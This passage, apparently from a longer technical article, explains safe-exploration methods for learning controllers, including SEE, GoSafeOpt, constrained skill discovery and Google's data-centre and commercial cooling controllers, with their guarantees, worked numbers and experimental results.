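Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can't grow unless data collected inside it change the model outside it. Without an assumption such as $L$, the robot could learn everything about the zone and still learn nothing about the pairs outside it.

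To find the largest zone in the first step, the algorithm computes

$$G(s,a)=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma\max_{s'\in\hat f(s,a)}\;\min_{a'}\,G(s',a'),$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes the worst result on each list, followed by the safest available action. If the system could then break a limit after three steps, $G$ is $\gamma^3$, or 0.729 with $\gamma$ at 0.9. If it can always avoid breaking one, $G$ is 0, and the pair belongs to the zone.

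Removing every impossible result in the second step is much harder. For each result, the algorithm would have to check whether any complete model that respects $L$ contains it, and nobody knows a fast way to do this. SEE therefore removes a result only if it lies too far from every listed result of some other pair. Some impossible results remain, which can only make the system more cautious.

The lists never get longer, so a zone that is feasible in one round remains feasible in the next, and the zone never shrinks. Because there are finitely many states and actions, the lists and the zone must eventually stop changing, and the system has then reached the equilibrium. The final zone may still be smaller than the true one.

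### How sharply the starting knowledge matters

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated machines and reported no violations. It found the whole true feasible zone for a cart on a track in 8 rounds. It found 96 per cent of the zone in 10 rounds for a small vehicle driving round an obstacle, but only 52 per cent in 14 rounds for a pendulum. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the pendulum's zone is impossible to clear safely or the simplified second step stopped the growth early.

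The cart also shows how much depends on the constant. Its true value is 1.73.

| Assumed $L$ | Rounds | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

When $L$ was overestimated by 16 per cent, the cart found almost none of the zone. A slightly smaller seed had the same effect. The cart normally started with exact knowledge of 39 of the 6,355 state-action pairs, all near its resting point. When it started with 15, it found 0.44 per cent of the zone instead of all of it.

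When a machine's constant $L$ is unknown, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the exploration gives a reasonable result. They warn that the estimate must not fall below the true value. But the zone keeps growing even when the estimate is too low, so a large zone doesn't show that the estimate is still high enough. They also suggest estimating $L$ statistically from the steepest changes in recorded data, but this can miss a steeper change outside the data.

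The test machines were small because the computation can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The method also assumes that each run can start from any state. This is easy in a simulator, but somebody would have to put a physical pendulum in each position and set it moving at the right speed.

### Trying settings beyond a gap

Better knowledge doesn't help a system reach a safe setting if the settings it would have to test along the way are dangerous. Suppose a robot arm works safely at stiffness settings from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 8, but collides with a wall at settings in between. SafeOpt uses results from similar settings to judge whether a new one is safe, so if it starts at 2, it can't get past 3, even if the best setting is 7.

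*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) lets the arm try such a setting before anyone has proved it safe. Its algorithm first explores near the known settings, as SafeOpt does. It then tries an unproved setting, measuring the arm's state throughout, and switches back to a known setting if the arm gets too far from familiar states.

The algorithm collects these backups from its own safe runs, so nobody has to supply them. If a setting kept the arm safe over a whole run, it can serve as a backup from any state the arm passed through, because what happens next under that setting depends only on the current state.

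During the trial, the arm may continue from state $x$ only if the algorithm has recorded a state $x_s$ and a setting $a_s$ for which

$$l(a_s)\ge L_x\left(\lVert x-x_s\rVert+\Xi\right).$$

Here $l(a_s)$ is a cautious estimate of the smallest safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, in a run with $a_s$. $L_x$ limits how much this margin can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the farthest the state can move between two measurements.

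Suppose a backup keeps the arm at least 10 cm from the wall, $L_x$ is 1 and $\Xi$ is 2 cm. If the nearest recorded state is 7 cm away, adding $\Xi$ gives 9 cm, which is less than 10 cm, so the trial continues. At the next measurement the distance is 9 cm and the sum is 11 cm, so the backup takes over with at least 1 cm to spare. In general, a trial that passed the last check can have moved by at most $\Xi$ since then, so the backup always takes over in time.

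If the trial ends without a switch, the setting was safe, and the algorithm starts exploring around it. Otherwise, the algorithm puts the setting aside and reconsiders it when it has more backups. An earlier algorithm, *GoSafe* (2021), also looked for separate safe regions, but Sukhija and colleagues explain that it struggles when more than three numbers describe the state. Their own algorithm handled states described by six or seven numbers.

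### What the jump costs

GoSafeOpt can find new safe settings that are separated from the known ones by unsafe settings, but it can't cross unsafe states to reach new safe states. The robot arm has to stay close to states it has already visited while it tries an unfamiliar setting. A rover that can't cross a ravine would therefore never reach the safe plateau on the other side.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe. They also prove that the algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe setting if that setting is "discoverable", meaning that at some point the algorithm has a safe setting from which it can reach the best one in small, proven steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a jump will land in the right region.

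The method assumes more than SafeOpt does, including known bounds $L_x$ and $\Xi$ and a system without random disturbances. It also has to judge safety by the worst single moment, such as the closest approach to the wall. It can't use a limit on a total added up over time, because a trial and its backup could each stay within that limit but exceed it together.

In a simulated task where the arm had to reach a target, GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and almost the best setting, while SafeOpt barely improved on its starting point. Over 20 runs of 200 trials, GoSafeOpt was safe 99.9 per cent of the time on average and SafeOpt 100 per cent. GoSafeOpt's failures occurred during ordinary local exploration in the new region, not during the jumps. In a harder task, a method that allowed unsafe trials performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 of them, while GoSafeOpt had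 none.

GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt for a real robot arm that had to follow a path past a wall, and neither method had an unsafe trial in three runs of 50 trials each. Sukhija and colleagues couldn't show that this task had separate safe regions. The best value for two of the three controller settings was 1.2, where 1 is the manufacturer's choice. But 1.2 was also the highest value the researchers allowed, so a higher value might work even better.

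### Capabilities close to the limits

The same problem arises whenever the limit of a capability is also the limit of safety. If a car may not let its wheels slip and can't rule out a slip when braking at 8 m/s², it can learn that braking at 6 m/s² is safe, but not that 8 would be too. At 20 m/s, it therefore has to allow 33 m to stop, although 25 m would be enough.

Near a limit, a system also has fewer actions it can safely try and learn from. Yang and colleagues' cart has 40 units of track and can change its speed by at most 2 units per step. If it starts at the right-hand end and moves left at 11 units per step, full braking stops it after 36 units. Braking by 1 instead of 2 in the first step would take it 41 units, past the end of the track, so full braking is the only action it may try in that state. Stricter safety thresholds likewise left Brogat-Motte and colleagues' simulated vehicle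 fewer controls to try, and it learned much less as a result.

Some robots look for many different behaviours instead of the best way to do one task. This is known as skill discovery, and *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents a method, URSA, for doing it on physical robots. A list of numbers $z$ describes each skill, for instance a walking speed and a turning rate. For each $z$, the robot solves

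$$\max V(s,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert(1-\gamma)\,\psi(s,z)-z\rVert_2\le\delta,\quad C(s,z)\le 0.$$

$V$ is the expected reward. The term $(1-\gamma)\psi$ is the robot's expected average behaviour, and the first constraint requires this behaviour to match the description closely. $C$ is the expected future safety cost, for example from falling. The second constraint applies to each skill separately, so many harmless skills can't make up for a dangerous one. But the robot learns $C$ from data, so an unsafe skill can look safe while the estimate is still poor.

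Comparing the number of skills a robot finds with and without the constraint can exaggerate the loss, because an unrestricted robot also finds many ways to fall. Suppose it finds 100 skills, 30 of which end in a fall, and a restricted robot finds 60 safe ones. The totals differ by 40, but the restricted robot finds only 10 fewer useful skills.

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses people's preferences to guide robots' search for new skills. In most of its simulated rooms, the robots discovered behaviours that matched those preferences, such as keeping out of marked hazard areas. A weight sets how much the preferences matter relative to the variety of skills. The method suits cases where nobody can write down a measure of danger, but it discourages dangerous skills without forbidding them. With a negative weight, it can discover behaviours that people reject.

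### Cooling within fixed ranges

Cooling systems show what restricted exploration can achieve outside a laboratory. In 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, described a controller for the fans and water valves on the server floor of a large Google data centre. It started with no model of how they affected temperature and air pressure, and learned one by varying them at random:

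$$u_{t+1}=\max\left(u_{\min},\,\min(u_{\max},\,u_t+v_t)\right).$$

Here $u_t$ is a fan speed or valve opening, and $v_t$ is a random change of limited size, drawn every 30 seconds. Past data determined the range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$. If the range for a fan were 40 to 80 per cent and the largest change 5 points, a fan at 78 would end up between 73 and 80. Without past data, Lazic and colleagues would start with a narrow range and widen it gradually.

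They compared models learned from different data by letting each control the floor for about a day. The table gives the average relative cost of power and water while temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| What the model learned from | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random variation | 110.2 |
| A week of logs from the old controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of always taking the action that looked best | 140.4 |

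The order was the same for warm and cool water and for high and low server loads. Three hours of data with deliberate variation were more useful than a week of ordinary data, because the old controllers held conditions so steady that the logs contained little information about the effects of changes. The ranges are a weaker safeguard than a proof, though, because each fan may have run at its minimum before without all of them ever having done so at once.

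Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a related Google method to two sites that were not data centres. One was a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules. It then kept an action $a$ only if

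$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

for each of 24 further limits, such as a maximum water temperature. Here $\mu_c$ is the predicted value, $\sigma_c$ is the disagreement between several neural networks, and $u$ is the limit. With a limit of 8 °C and $\alpha$ at 1, a prediction of 7.6 passes if the disagreement is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.5. Among the remaining actions, the controller sometimes favoured those whose energy use was most uncertain, in order to learn more.

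Each test lasted three months, and the controller alternated daily with the existing rule-based one. At similar temperatures and loads, it used 9 per cent less energy than the old controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. For example, it learned to run the cooling towers harder, which could save more energy in the chillers than the towers used. The permitted settings therefore allowed useful capabilities that the engineers' rules did not include. The new controller sometimes broke some of the 24 limits, about as often as the old one did.

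The restriction also excluded safe actions. Luo and colleagues found several occasions when the old controller took actions that their controller would have chosen but wasn't allowed to take. In other cases the rules conflicted and left no permitted action. Engineers and building managers had to find the unnecessary rules and relax them. The system couldn't do this itself because it couldn't find out whether a forbidden action was harmless.

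Existing records are sometimes enough to train a controller. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a controller trained on recorded data saved 14 to 21 per cent of energy in a working data centre. Luo and colleagues' logs were less useful. The old controller had hardly varied the settings, so their model learned to ignore them. They eventually trained it only on data from their own controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old one.

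### Learning the rest elsewhere

The main argument against exploring only from safe states is that a machine can make its mistakes in simulation instead. Yang and colleagues agree that a system trained in an accurate simulator doesn't need safe exploration, but they argue that such simulators are rare for complex physical machines and that even a well-trained system meets unfamiliar conditions once deployed. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their cooling plants, so they had to learn from the plants themselves.

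Even an inaccurate simulator can help by showing where to look. Sukhija and colleagues found the separate safe region by testing a grid of settings in simulation. Many of those settings were unsafe, so they couldn't run the same test on the real arm. A rough simulator could suggest a setting on the far side of a gap, and the real arm could then try it with a backup ready. If the simulator was wrong, the backup would take over and the arm would lose only one trial.

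Supervised tests are better suited to capabilities that appear only at the system's limits. A test driver on an empty track can brake until the wheels slip and measure the car's maximum braking rate, 8 m/s², which the car couldn't safely discover on the road. The tests needn't cover everything, since Yang and colleagues' cart needed exact knowledge of only 24 more state-action pairs to go from less than 1 per cent of its zone to all of it. But the driver's measurement applies only to those tyres and that surface. On a wet road, the car would again have to start from a braking rate it knows is safe there.
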